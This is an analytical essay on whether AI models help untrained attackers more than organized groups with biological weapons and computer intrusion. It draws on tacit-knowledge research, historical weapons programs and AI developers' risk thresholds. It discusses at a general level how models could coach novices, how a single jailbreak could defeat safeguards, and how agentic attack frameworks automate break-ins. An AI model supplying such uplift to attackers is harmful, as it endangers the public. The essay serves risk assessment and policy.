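# Does AI Help Low-Skill Attackers More Than Organized Groups?

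## Skill, information and what counts as help from AI

Two people can have the same written instructions, but only one may be able to carry them out. *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera's essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, gives the example of moving liquid in a biology lab with a pipette, which is a very precise eye dropper. A protocol may contain the instruction "pipette gently". A researcher with years of lab experience knows how hard to press with the thumb for a particular liquid and pipette, while a newcomer following the same protocol spoils the sample and cannot tell why.

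Much of the written material on building weapons and breaking into computer networks has been public for decades, but few of the people who might misuse it have had the skill to do so. AI models could narrow this gap between information and skill, because they can answer follow-up questions, suggest why an attempt failed and, in computing, do the work themselves. It is a separate and probably harder question whether amateurs would gain more from this than organized groups, which already have some of the skill and can use the same models.

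### Amateurs, organizations and the people in between

A low-skill decentralized actor is a person or loose network with little relevant training, no command structure and few resources. An organized group is a body with members, money, division of labor and continuity, such as a state unit, a criminal enterprise or a structured terrorist group. These are the two ends of a range, and real actors can have traits from both.

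An attacker can be highly skilled without belonging to any organization, such as a lone insider with ten years of technical training and a grudge. An online community can have thousands of members and nobody in charge. Most of them know little, but a question posted there may reach someone who knows the answer. A criminal who rents ready-made attack software has little skill and relies on the developer who wrote it, and perhaps on a whole business that maintains it. Whether that criminal counts as an amateur or as a peripheral part of an organization depends on whether one counts the supplier.

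The bundling makes evidence easy to misread. If researchers give AI to one group of untrained students, withhold it from another, and compare the results, they learn what AI does for people who lack skill, but nothing about people who lack money, premises or colleagues. A real amateur usually lacks those too. Similarly, an attack by the trained technician using an AI model is poor evidence about amateurs, even if the technician worked alone.

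### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Explicit knowledge is what one person can write down and another can follow. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice, or from others who have it, and find hard to put into words. The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi was writing about how science advances. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) summarizes his view that scientists rely both on explicit methods and on know-how passed on through traditions, learned practices and unstated standards. The economist Friedrich Hayek had made a related argument about markets in 1945. Buyers and sellers act on local understanding that they often could not fully state, and prices reflect the combined result.

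In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) define tacit knowledge more practically, as knowledge that bears on a technical project and that people cannot easily articulate. Under this definition, know-how stops being tacit once somebody puts it into words, which is a large part of why they doubt that tacit knowledge is a dependable barrier.

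Much of what people call tacit knowledge is probably just unwritten. One of Olvera's examples is an incubator that runs hot when the weather warms the room, a problem that a note taped to the door would solve. Another is a bubble in a sample that throws off a measurement. A reader of the essay with laboratory experience replied that first-year chemistry students learn to spot such bubbles, that basic hand-eye coordination is enough for most of the liquid handling, and that the essay exaggerates slightly. Olvera reports that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts at a pipetting task. Both accounts rest on experience, not measurement, and they may well be about different tasks. But the reader has a point about the examples, because some of them describe facts that a teacher or an AI model could pass on in a sentence.

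The remaining know-how is inherently harder to put into words. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the hands and senses. A cook can feel when dough has been kneaded enough, and a surgeon can feel how hard to pull a stitch before the tissue tears. Both can describe the feeling, which helps a learner recognize it, but the learner still needs hours of practice.

Communal tacit knowledge is knowledge that a team holds collectively and maintains by working together. A restaurant kitchen may have every recipe on a card, but the cards do not cover how the grill cook times the fish by the sounds from the sauce station, or who steps in when an order comes back. No single cook could write all of this down, and if half the crew were replaced, dinner would be late even with the same recipes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies why weapons programs fail, considers this kind of knowledge very important.

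Of these kinds of knowledge, facts that nobody wrote down are the easiest for AI to help with, since a model can supply them. A model can also coach people in somatic knowledge, and Olvera expects video feedback and laboratory robots to take over more of the handwork in time, though today's automated laboratories need experts to calibrate them for each new workflow. AI's effect on communal knowledge is harder to judge. A lone person has no team to draw on but also none to coordinate, so for a small enough job the lack of communal knowledge may not matter. An organized group has to build this knowledge and can lose it when people leave.

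Unlike laboratory work, computer intrusion requires almost no manual skill. A model with access to a computer and a network can carry out steps of an intrusion itself, while it could only describe the steps of a laboratory procedure. Findings from one field therefore apply poorly to the other.

### Help compared with what?

Uplift is how much better someone does with AI than they would with only the other resources available to them, such as the internet. Its size therefore depends heavily on what those other resources are.

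An AI model's uplift depends on what it is compared with. Plumbing, which Olvera names as another trade that people learn by apprenticeship, can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose 100 householders each have a leaking pipe. With no help, 10 of them stop the leak. With a search engine and instructional videos, 50 do. With an AI model, 60 do, and with a plumber on the telephone, 80 do. The model's uplift is then 50 householders compared with no help, 10 compared with the internet, and minus 20 compared with the plumber.

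The right comparison for AI is the help a person could otherwise have had. Nearly everyone has the internet, so a trial that compares AI with nothing at all will overstate how much AI helps. An organized group with money could realistically hire an expert. A lone amateur planning a crime mostly could not, since the amateur may be unable to pay and cannot easily explain the job without exposing the plan. A model about as good as a middling consultant might therefore help the amateur a lot and add rather little for a group that already employs a consultant. This is a reason to expect amateurs to gain more, but it is far from proof, because a group also has more tasks to give a model and more people who can notice when its advice is wrong.

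When the baseline is "the internet", it keeps changing, because ordinary search now includes AI answers. If testers compare each new model with whatever was available the month before, every step can look small even as the total grows large. They can avoid this by fixing the baseline at a date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines the levels of ability the company considers dangerous, uses unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic, for one of its thresholds, uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The public gained capable chatbots between those dates, so the same model will show more uplift against the 2021 baseline.

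Researchers often use two measures of how much AI helps. Relative gain is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, and absolute gain is the rate with AI minus the rate without it. Someone who rarely succeeds without AI can therefore have a very large relative gain and still fail nearly every time.

### Separate thresholds for novices and experts

Anthropic and OpenAI, which build some of the most capable models, treat help to amateurs and help to experts as different dangers. Each publishes a framework listing the AI abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, and in chemistry and biology both set one threshold for help to novices and a higher one for help to people who already have skill.

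Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 8, 2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain, and then use, known kinds of weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher threshold covers novel weapons whose consequences could equal or exceed those of COVID-19. It assumes a well-resourced team, which Anthropic pictures as having millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programs. A model crosses this threshold if it lets such a team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds of people worldwide.

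The March 2025 version of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs". The current wording on chemical and biological weapons, last revised in May 2026, no longer refers to governments and would cover any team with enough money and training.

The safeguards Anthropic recommends also depend on the type of user. For the novice threshold, it recommends that developers restrict or closely monitor what models do for users, make those measures hard to get around, and guard against opportunistic theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). For the threshold about well-resourced teams, it recommends protection that would hold against well-staffed adversaries, including ones who try to steal the weights. Anthropic gave part of its reasoning in a May 2025 revision. It associated less skilled users with the threat of large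 numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, which it considered more likely to happen through one trick that defeats the safeguards everywhere than through theft.

OpenAI's thresholds are similar. A model reaches the High level if it gives "novice" actors, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. It reaches the Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to equipment, it can complete the whole process for a regulated or novel biological threat with no human involved. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, uses the same two definitions for its Tier 2 and Tier 3. These definitions may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after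 the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

Neither company's novice is a complete beginner. A finding that AI helps people with a science degree would not necessarily apply to people with no training.

To be tracked under OpenAI's rules, a harm must be "net new", meaning that existing tools could not already produce it at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of actor. A harm that a state laboratory could cause decades ago therefore counts as new once a novice can cause it. The harm must also be "severe", which the Preparedness Framework defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, which is closer to what a lone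 attacker might plausibly cause.

For computer attacks, the distinction between novices and experts is much less clear. OpenAI's 2025 High threshold concerns removing bottlenecks to large-scale operations and doesn't specify a type of user. The corresponding tier in the governance framework refers to "small organizations". At the Critical level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out a novel attack given only a goal. The user's skill isn't part of this definition, so access to the model is what separates one user from another. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1, 2026, that Astra was the company's first model to meet this threshold.

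In biology, Anthropic and OpenAI both first acted on the novice threshold as a precaution. Anthropic switched on stronger protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because, as it later explained, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic science backgrounds. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. These decisions are sensible enough as precautions, but they are weak evidence that novices had gained the ability to cause such harm.

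The definitions also don't specify what share of novices a model would have to enable. In the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic objected that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a million people tried, that would be the difference between 100 successes and a million. Very few people would ever try, though, so a threshold based on the share who succeed also needs an estimate of how many would try.

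The thresholds also don't show who gains more. Each company's lower threshold covers novices and known weapons, while its higher one covers skilled people and new weapons, so the user and the difficulty of the task change together. Helping an expert work faster on a known weapon meets neither threshold. A model can lower barriers for experts and still fall in OpenAI's lowest tier, and one that has passed the novice threshold but not the expert one could still help experts more than novices.

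## The case that AI can stand in for missing skill

Safeguards that stop a model from helping novices are worth having only if the model can supply what novices lack. Brent and McKelvey make the fullest case that models can do this in biology. They argue against reassuring assessments like *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which concluded that the public models of the time did not meaningfully raise the risk of a biological attack beyond what the internet already allowed.

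Brent and McKelvey argue that people can put into words much of what passes for tacit knowledge, and that determined people without training have completed hard technical projects from written sources. They add that a language model can break such a project into parts, explain each one and answer questions as the work goes on. They conclude that assessments understate the danger if they treat tacit knowledge as a barrier that will stop amateurs, and they think many of the AI companies' own assessments do this.

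### Putting skill into words

Brent and McKelvey treat tacit knowledge as a set of separate abilities. They argue that people could make each one explicit, and that a model could then give guidance on it. As evidence, they review past efforts to write down how scientists construct viruses, which they take to show that text can convey how to do such work.

Part of this is true by their definition, since anything a model can explain no longer counts as tacit. The definition can't settle how much a novice would still be missing after hearing everything anyone could say, which is a factual question.

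Some evidence comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, written by SecureBio, a nonprofit in Boston. People and AI models taking the test try to explain why experiments went wrong. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, described the results on the 80,000 Hours podcast in early 2026. Virologists scored 22% on questions from their own specialties and the best teams of experts about 40%, while OpenAI's best model of early 2025 scored about 45%. Moulange thinks these results refute the claim that tacit knowledge would always be a barrier, but accepts that the test leaves out physical skills such as holding a pipette.

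Jasper Götting, a SecureBio researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, was initially shocked that a model could do so well without years in a laboratory. He thinks people call this knowledge tacit because nobody can keep so many scattered facts in mind without long experience to attach them to, but a model can.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also reports a multiple-choice test, on things a person could normally learn only by tracking down a paper's authors, knowing people in the field or having tried the procedure. Every model OpenAI tested scored above 63%, the score of a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus. The high scores support Brent and McKelvey's claim that much laboratory know-how can be put into words. But multiple-choice questions can cover only what somebody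 has already put into words, so the test doesn't measure manual skill.

Experts may not even need to explain their skills themselves. According to *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a model can analyze what experts do, identify patterns the experts could not have described, and turn these into decision steps for novices. This presumably works better for judgment calls that leave a record than for physical skills, such as how hard to press with a thumb.

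*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarizes Collins and Thorne's 2026 argument that language models have a different limit. They say scientists decide which papers to take seriously using an understanding formed by talking within small, closed groups of experts, which current models cannot reach. An amateur relying on a model would lack that filter. Collins and Thorne also attribute much of the models' apparent progress to people writing down and formalizing what they used to say aloud, and conclude that the intelligence belongs to those people. That may be right, but it does little to weaken Brent and McKelvey's argument, because a correct answer is just as useful to a novice regardless of whose intelligence produced it.

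### Amateurs who managed it

Brent and McKelvey's main example of an untrained person succeeding is the Norwegian extremist who taught himself, largely from online sources, to make the explosives for his 2011 attack. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, they assert his chemistry was easily more complex than the lab work animal viruses require.

One success refutes the claim that an untrained person can never do such work, but it is poor evidence of how often untrained people succeed, because those who fail or give up seldom leave a detailed account. Someone who started from the case of Aum Shinrikyo instead would get the opposite impression. The Japanese cult recruited scientists and had hundreds of millions of dollars, and its 1995 sarin attack killed 13 people, by the count in CTC Sentinel (2026).

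The comparison between chemistry and biology is also weaker than it looks. A procedure can have many complicated steps and still work despite small errors. Olvera points out that a trace of contamination usually makes no difference in chemistry, whereas a single stray bacterium in a culture can multiply and take over within hours. Mastering chemistry procedures therefore doesn't necessarily show a talent for biology.

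Another problem with using a 2011 case to argue about AI is that the attacker had no language model. If the internet and persistence were enough for him, tacit knowledge was a weak barrier, but a model might have added little to what he already had.

A small trial partly supports the same view. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people attempted basic biology procedures in a real laboratory, some with its Claude model and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift from Claude, but everyone did surprisingly well, which it took as a hint that tacit knowledge may hold people back less than many had suggested. The evidence is weak because the pilot had only eight participants and the procedures were easy. It also supports only what Brent and McKelvey argue about tacit knowledge, not what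 they argue about AI's help, since amateurs may be more capable than experts assume even without AI.

### Advice while the work goes on

Brent and McKelvey held conversations with three models from 2024, ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, about a demanding task in virology. They judged the answers against a list of "elements of success", the things that any goal-directed technical project needs, such as getting materials and carrying out procedures. They found the guidance accurate and concluded that models could already guide motivated users toward biological weapons. The result doesn't show what a user would encounter today, because newer models know far more and some developers now run filters that block such conversations.

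People who share this view tend to stress a model's interactive help more than the information it provides. Anthropic argues that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material, and that a website can't help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, likewise worries in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) about a model that walks an average person through a long process over weeks or months, the way tech support walks a customer through fixing a computer. Harvard's Belfer Center also thinks models can substitute for knowledge that used to take decades of experience, and considers this lowering of barriers the most immediate risk of misuse.

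Direct replies to Brent and McKelvey's paper are scarce, but the obvious objection is that describing a task is different from enabling someone to do it. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, which is broadly sympathetic to the paper, asks whether AI lowers the barrier or only makes the written parts of the work "look deceptively easy". Tech support works because the customer can usually report what is on the screen. A novice in a laboratory may not notice that anything has gone wrong, or may describe the wrong thing, so that even a good answer from the model doesn't address the actual problem. According to Transformer, models can troubleshoot specific problems for people who know what to ask.

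The argument depends on the advice being accurate, and Brent and McKelvey provide evidence that it is. Their evidence does not settle whether a novice could have held the same conversations and then acted on them. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit in its own trials, in which people write plans. It calls the trials imperfect proxies because a real attempt also depends on tacit knowledge, materials and persistence.

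Their conclusion about safety assessments holds only for those that assume a lack of tacit knowledge stops amateurs. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* mostly argued instead that models added little to what was already on the internet, and that no harm occurs until someone physically tests and releases a biological agent. Those claims may well be outdated, but an argument about tacit knowledge does not refute them.

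The two camps partly agree about testing. Brent and McKelvey want benchmarks built around the tasks that a real project involves, and Olvera, who thinks tacit knowledge is a real barrier, also complains that most evaluations measure textbook knowledge. They disagree about whether current tests understate or overstate the danger. Brent and McKelvey expect better tests to reveal more danger, and in an early version of their paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (June 2025), they warned that it might already be too late for such tests to make a meaningful difference.

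### Software that does the work

In computer intrusion, a model can do the work itself instead of explaining how to do it. Agentic attack frameworks are software that directs AI models through many stages of an intrusion with little human input. ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (December 2026) covers the best-known one. In the article, Adam Meyers, who heads counter-adversary operations at the security company CrowdStrike, said that a few years ago a would-be hacker might have had the intent but lacked the computer skills. With these tools, he said, "capability has been outsourced, and now you only need the intent to be successful".

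This argument is stronger than Brent and McKelvey's because a critic can't point to a gap between describing an action and carrying it out. If the software works, the user doesn't have to learn anything or understand any of the steps it takes.

Taken literally, though, the claim goes too far. The user still needs the software and a capable model to run it, and has to choose a target and turn the break-in into money or damage without getting caught. The software handles only part of this. "Intent" is also too broad a word for the rest, since it can mean anything from idle curiosity to months of planning.

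Meyers cautioned that the tools have not come up with new kinds of flaws or attacks. He said they do what human hackers would do, only faster and against more targets. Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian, who joked that even his grandmother could use ARTEX, also said speed was the main change. Ease of use matters most to beginners, but speed and volume are at least as useful to a skilled crew, which already knows what to do with access to a hundred networks.

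The argument from automation does not yet apply to biology, where automated laboratories still depend on experts. Even the most skeptical biosecurity experts Olvera interviewed expected general-purpose robots to change that. If they do, Meyers's reasoning would apply to biology too, and much of the dispute about tacit knowledge would no longer matter.

### Motive without ability

Even a modest gain for each person could be dangerous if enough people have the motive. Amodei thinks ability and motive rarely go together. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while the loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill or the discipline. AI could break this pattern, because "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". Amodei says Anthropic's measurements by mid-2025 suggested that models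 were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Those gains are relative, so the added danger depends heavily on how likely success was without AI and how many people would try.

The historical record fits his premise. Transformer notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says that having the skills doesn't necessarily make someone want to use them this way. But the record also fits the less alarming explanation that hardly anyone, skilled or unskilled, wants to kill people with a disease.

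*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organization GovAI, estimates how much AI could raise the risk of one to five attackers causing an epidemic. It supposes that AI enables an additional 10% of people with bachelor's degrees in science, engineering or mathematics to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Without further safeguards, the yearly probability of such an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to about 1%, adding roughly 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower estimates, with a median rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

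These estimates assume that AI reaches that level, and their ranges are very wide. Righetti estimates that about 1% of such graduates could do the work today, so the scenario multiplies that share by eleven, far more than the doubling or tripling that Amodei mentions. The model also assumes that AI would double the very small share of these graduates who try in a given year. Some of the added risk therefore comes from more attempts, which a laboratory test of skill could not detect.

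Amodei thinks the best objection is one he has rarely seen raised, that people who could misuse a model may not do so. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and would take months of patience that most disturbed individuals don't have. He calls this flimsy protection, since the motive has to arise only once, and adds that ideological terrorists can be very patient. His example is the 9/11 hijackers, but they belonged to al-Qaeda, which had money, training and a chain of command. So although the example is a good reason to worry about terrorists using AI, it is much weaker evidence that lone amateurs are the main danger.

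Someone can accept the rest of the argument without believing that amateurs gain most. Brent and McKelvey complained in the June version that benchmarks overlook help to both skilled people and nonexperts. Moulange considers the old claim about tacit knowledge refuted, but still expects the largest gains among trained individuals and moderately capable groups, and suspects that many novices would fail even with a model's help. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices.

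## The case that skill and organization still decide who succeeds

AI may do less for amateurs than Brent and McKelvey fear, for two separate reasons. The first is that a lack of skill still stops nearly everyone who tries to build a biological weapon, with or without a model. The second is that models mostly help people who already have enough skill to judge the answers. These reasons have different consequences, though people often confuse them. AI changes rather little about who can build such a weapon if skill is still a barrier for everyone, but it may change a good deal if skilled people gain most. In that case, the main worry is trained individuals and organized groups.

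### Know-how that a program has to build

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015) that developing biological weapons is slow, difficult and expensive, and rarely gives the expected results however much a program spends. In her account, programs struggled to build up the necessary know-how, and then to keep a team together so that the know-how survived; access to materials, equipment and documents seldom limited them.

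In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argues that policymakers missed this because they thought about biological weapons the way they thought about nuclear ones. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to get, so it makes sense to judge a nuclear program by its materials. Biological materials and equipment have ordinary medical and commercial uses and are much easier to buy, so analysts concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make.

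Her evidence comes largely from interviews she and a colleague did with scientists, technicians and managers from the old American and Soviet programs. The Americans had started from nothing but could recruit from the best universities. They told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew their agents well enough to use them as weapons. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union staffed a new institute with leading virologists, who needed about five years to learn weapons work even with people from an older weapons institute training them.

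Her most detailed example is a Soviet anthrax weapon, a case she also uses in her Georgetown Journal of International Affairs article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. A Russian institute designed the weapon and sent a plant in Kazakhstan about 400 pages of documentation along with samples. The plant's staff tried for two years to make it and failed. The designers then came to work beside them, but adapting the process to the new site took three more years, and the result differed from the original weapon.

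This is good evidence that documents were not enough, even for trained people with state support. But the staff couldn't ask questions of 400 pages of documents, as they could with a capable language model. A model might have helped the plant get through the first two years faster, though there is no way to know. The three years of adaptation look harder to shorten, because the staff spent them trying things out on their own equipment.

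Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to defining tacit knowledge as tips that someone could put into words, which is roughly how Brent and McKelvey define it. She accepts that some of it is like that, but thinks the rest is in habits people don't know they have, in teams, and in how an organization divides its work, and that no single person can possess all of it. It also transfers poorly from one biological agent to another, so a group that fails with one and switches to another more or less starts again.

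One of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's stories supports both sides. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported such good measurements of the quality of sapphire that Western scientists suspected them of lying. The method involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union broke up, a Soviet scientist visited a British laboratory and showed his colleagues the trick, which was to use oil from human skin instead of the animal grease they had been using. The British team still needed about a year to match the Soviet results. A model could pass on the trick in a sentence, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is about the year of practice.

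### Secrecy makes organizations worse at learning

Money and members don't guarantee that a group can learn. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, found that small state programs and Aum Shinrikyo faced the same constraints as large programs, and that secrecy made those constraints worse. A covert program separates its staff so that nobody knows enough to betray it, but someone who gets stuck may then not know that a colleague has solved the same problem. Leaders also promote people for loyalty, and the South African program at one point had a dentist running one of its facilities.

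Organized groups don't always have the advantage, because division of labor helps only if members can talk to each other, and secrecy within a group can prevent that. A lone attacker avoids this problem but has to cover every stage of the work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley criticizes assessments of new technology for mostly considering the first stage, designing an agent, when each later stage needs different skills and can ruin the earlier work. A language model could plausibly help with both problems by giving a lone attacker some of a team's range of skills and letting a member of a secretive group ask questions they can't ask colleagues, although the company that runs the model may be monitoring its use.

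Most of her evidence also concerns states that wanted large numbers of reliable military weapons. Amateurs might settle for much less, and a program that fell short of what its generals wanted might still have been able to kill many people.

Her interviews also show that experts' quick answers on this subject deserve little weight. She once asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said of course they could. When she asked him to go through the stages one at a time, he thought of something else they would have to know or obtain at each one, and by the end he had decided it wasn't so simple. American veterans did the same. However, a list of requirements doesn't establish how many people could meet them.

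### Copying the atomic bomb

The best-known historical argument of this kind is about nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing a bomb. They argued that if design work stopped and nobody trained a new generation, the weapons would in a qualified sense become uninvented, and anyone who wanted them back would have to do something like inventing them again.

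They summarized their evidence for newspaper readers the same year in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Physicists on the Manhattan Project had expected designing the bomb to be the easy part. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought its task would be too simple. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists, who were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original had taken. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, although some British scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

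The Soviet comparison does not isolate know-how because, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, the four years also include the work of producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), an article in the CIA's journal, describes a case that comes closer. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, opened in 1952. Its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed, and one did not even bring down the tower that held the device. The designers had also chosen new designs and unfamiliar materials, however, which may explain part of the failure.

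MacKenzie and Spinardi caution that their findings do not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly, which matters a great deal for amateurs.

Dennis likewise concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is "not a show stopper" but a "show slower". Programs without it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. A state can usually tolerate these setbacks, but a long enough delay may lead someone working alone, with little money and perhaps a passing obsession, to give up. An amateur could therefore gain more than a state from a tool that shortens the delay.

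What counts as tacit also changes over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a standard method for copying DNA. At first a laboratory could make it work only if it had a technician with "golden hands". Now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that one of her former students had studied the machine and found that it automates only one step, and that people still have to solve the problems it creates. They can both be right, because a machine can make a technique available to thousands of ordinary laboratories and still be of little use to someone who has never worked in one.

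### Forty years of predicted de-skilling

De-skilling is the idea that a new technology removes the need for expertise. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley traces such predictions about biological weapons back to the 1980s. People have made them about synthetic biology, DNA synthesis and the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and now make them about AI. She said on the podcast that ten years after the alarm about CRISPR, scientists were still learning how it works.

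In a 2013 talk written up by Patel, Kathleen Vogel, who studies how intelligence analysts judge biological threats, similarly argued that analysts concentrate on codified knowledge and forget the tacit knowledge needed to use it. In *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, Vogel warned that such blind spots could lead to future intelligence failures. According to a review by H-Diplo/ISSF, Vogel and Knight also contrasted two pictures of how biotechnology spreads. In the "revolution" picture, technology becomes broadly available and technical barriers erode. In the "evolution" picture, which they say academics tend to favor, innovation is slower and doesn't follow a straight line.

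A run of false alarms is only weak evidence that the next alarm will be false. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, gives a one-in-five chance that the next alarm is real after three false ones. That is far too high when the harm could be an epidemic. The rule also assumes that the cases are alike, and AI differs from the earlier technologies in at least one important way, which is that it can explain techniques to people. CRISPR gave people a new technique to learn, but it couldn't teach them that technique or help with the others they needed.

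Forecasters can also underestimate progress. The podcast's host pointed out that the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that solar panels would stop getting cheaper, but prices kept falling.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a chatbot's instructions, like a document on the internet, are still only explicit knowledge. The host suggested a slower route, in which the internet helps many more people learn biology properly and a few of them turn out to be dangerous. She replied that this information would also be incomplete and that its value depends on the user. That is true, but it doesn't really answer the host's point, because if AI is a good tutor, it will produce more people who can use the information.

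She does not claim that AI will never help anyone make a biological weapon. She wants analysts to ask how much it helps and with which step, and she agrees that even 10% would be a lot. A technology that made living agents behave predictably would worry her. She was much less worried by the host's example of an assistant that looks at a dish of cells and tells the user whether they are healthy, because she doubts a machine could capture that judgment. Chatbots now accept photographs, so researchers can test whether she is right.

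In *Anticipating Emerging Biotechnology Threats*, Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2018) asked for case studies of how people use gene editing in practice, to find out whether it differs from earlier advances. They were right to ask, and in doing so they admitted that the history alone couldn't settle the matter. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley now asks for similar studies of scientists who use AI. Those would show what trained people can do with it, but not what amateurs can do.

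### Who can tell when the model is wrong

The second argument is based on the fact that models make mistakes, and it applies even if the barrier isn't permanent. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley refers to recent experiments in which AI-written protocols and troubleshooting advice contained critical errors that a non-expert could not have spotted. An expert can catch more of them and direct the model toward the right problem, but still has to test its advice in the laboratory.

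The gap between experts and novices widens when an experiment fails, because the user has to work out whether the advice or their own handling was at fault. An expert can often narrow down the cause, while a novice may have no idea.

Experts can gain a large advantage from checking a model's advice, but that advantage can shrink quickly as models improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has 20 steps, a single uncorrected mistake ruins it, and a model gives the right advice 95% of the time at each step. A novice who follows all of it succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95^20), while an expert who catches nine in ten mistakes succeeds about 90% of the time. If the model is right 99% of the time, the novice succeeds 82% of the time and the expert 98%. The expert's advantage falls from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 1.2, even though the expert checks just as well.

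The example assumes that both of them carry out every step perfectly, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would dispute. It therefore shows only that the argument about checking gets weaker as models improve. Her podcast example of unreliable AI was an early ChatGPT that invented both quotations from a nuclear expert and his testimony to Congress. Developers are trying hard to remove errors like these, so it is risky to count on such errors to keep amateurs out.

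A novice may not need to judge the advice if trying it is quick and inexpensive. Someone who can't read code can still see whether a program runs, tell the model the result and try again, and software that controls a model can do this without the person. This often works for computer intrusion, because it is usually clear whether an attempt to get into a system succeeded. In a laboratory, results can take weeks or months, someone has to do the work by hand, and a result that looks right may be wrong. So the need for an expert to check the advice probably disappears much sooner in computing than in biology.

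### Do skilled people gain first?

If people with some training can make better use of a model, they will probably also benefit earlier. Models will have been helping them past specific obstacles for some time before one can guide a beginner through a long piece of laboratory work. Uplift for novices is then a late warning sign, and a developer that waits for it before adding safeguards will add them too late.

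Past attackers give this argument some support. Some of Aum Shinrikyo's members had graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and a senior biodefense researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes Aum's biological weapons staff as having essentially no relevant expertise. Both descriptions of Aum are fair, because a degree in one part of biology may be little help in another. So people can cite Aum as evidence either that experts are the danger or that novices fail.

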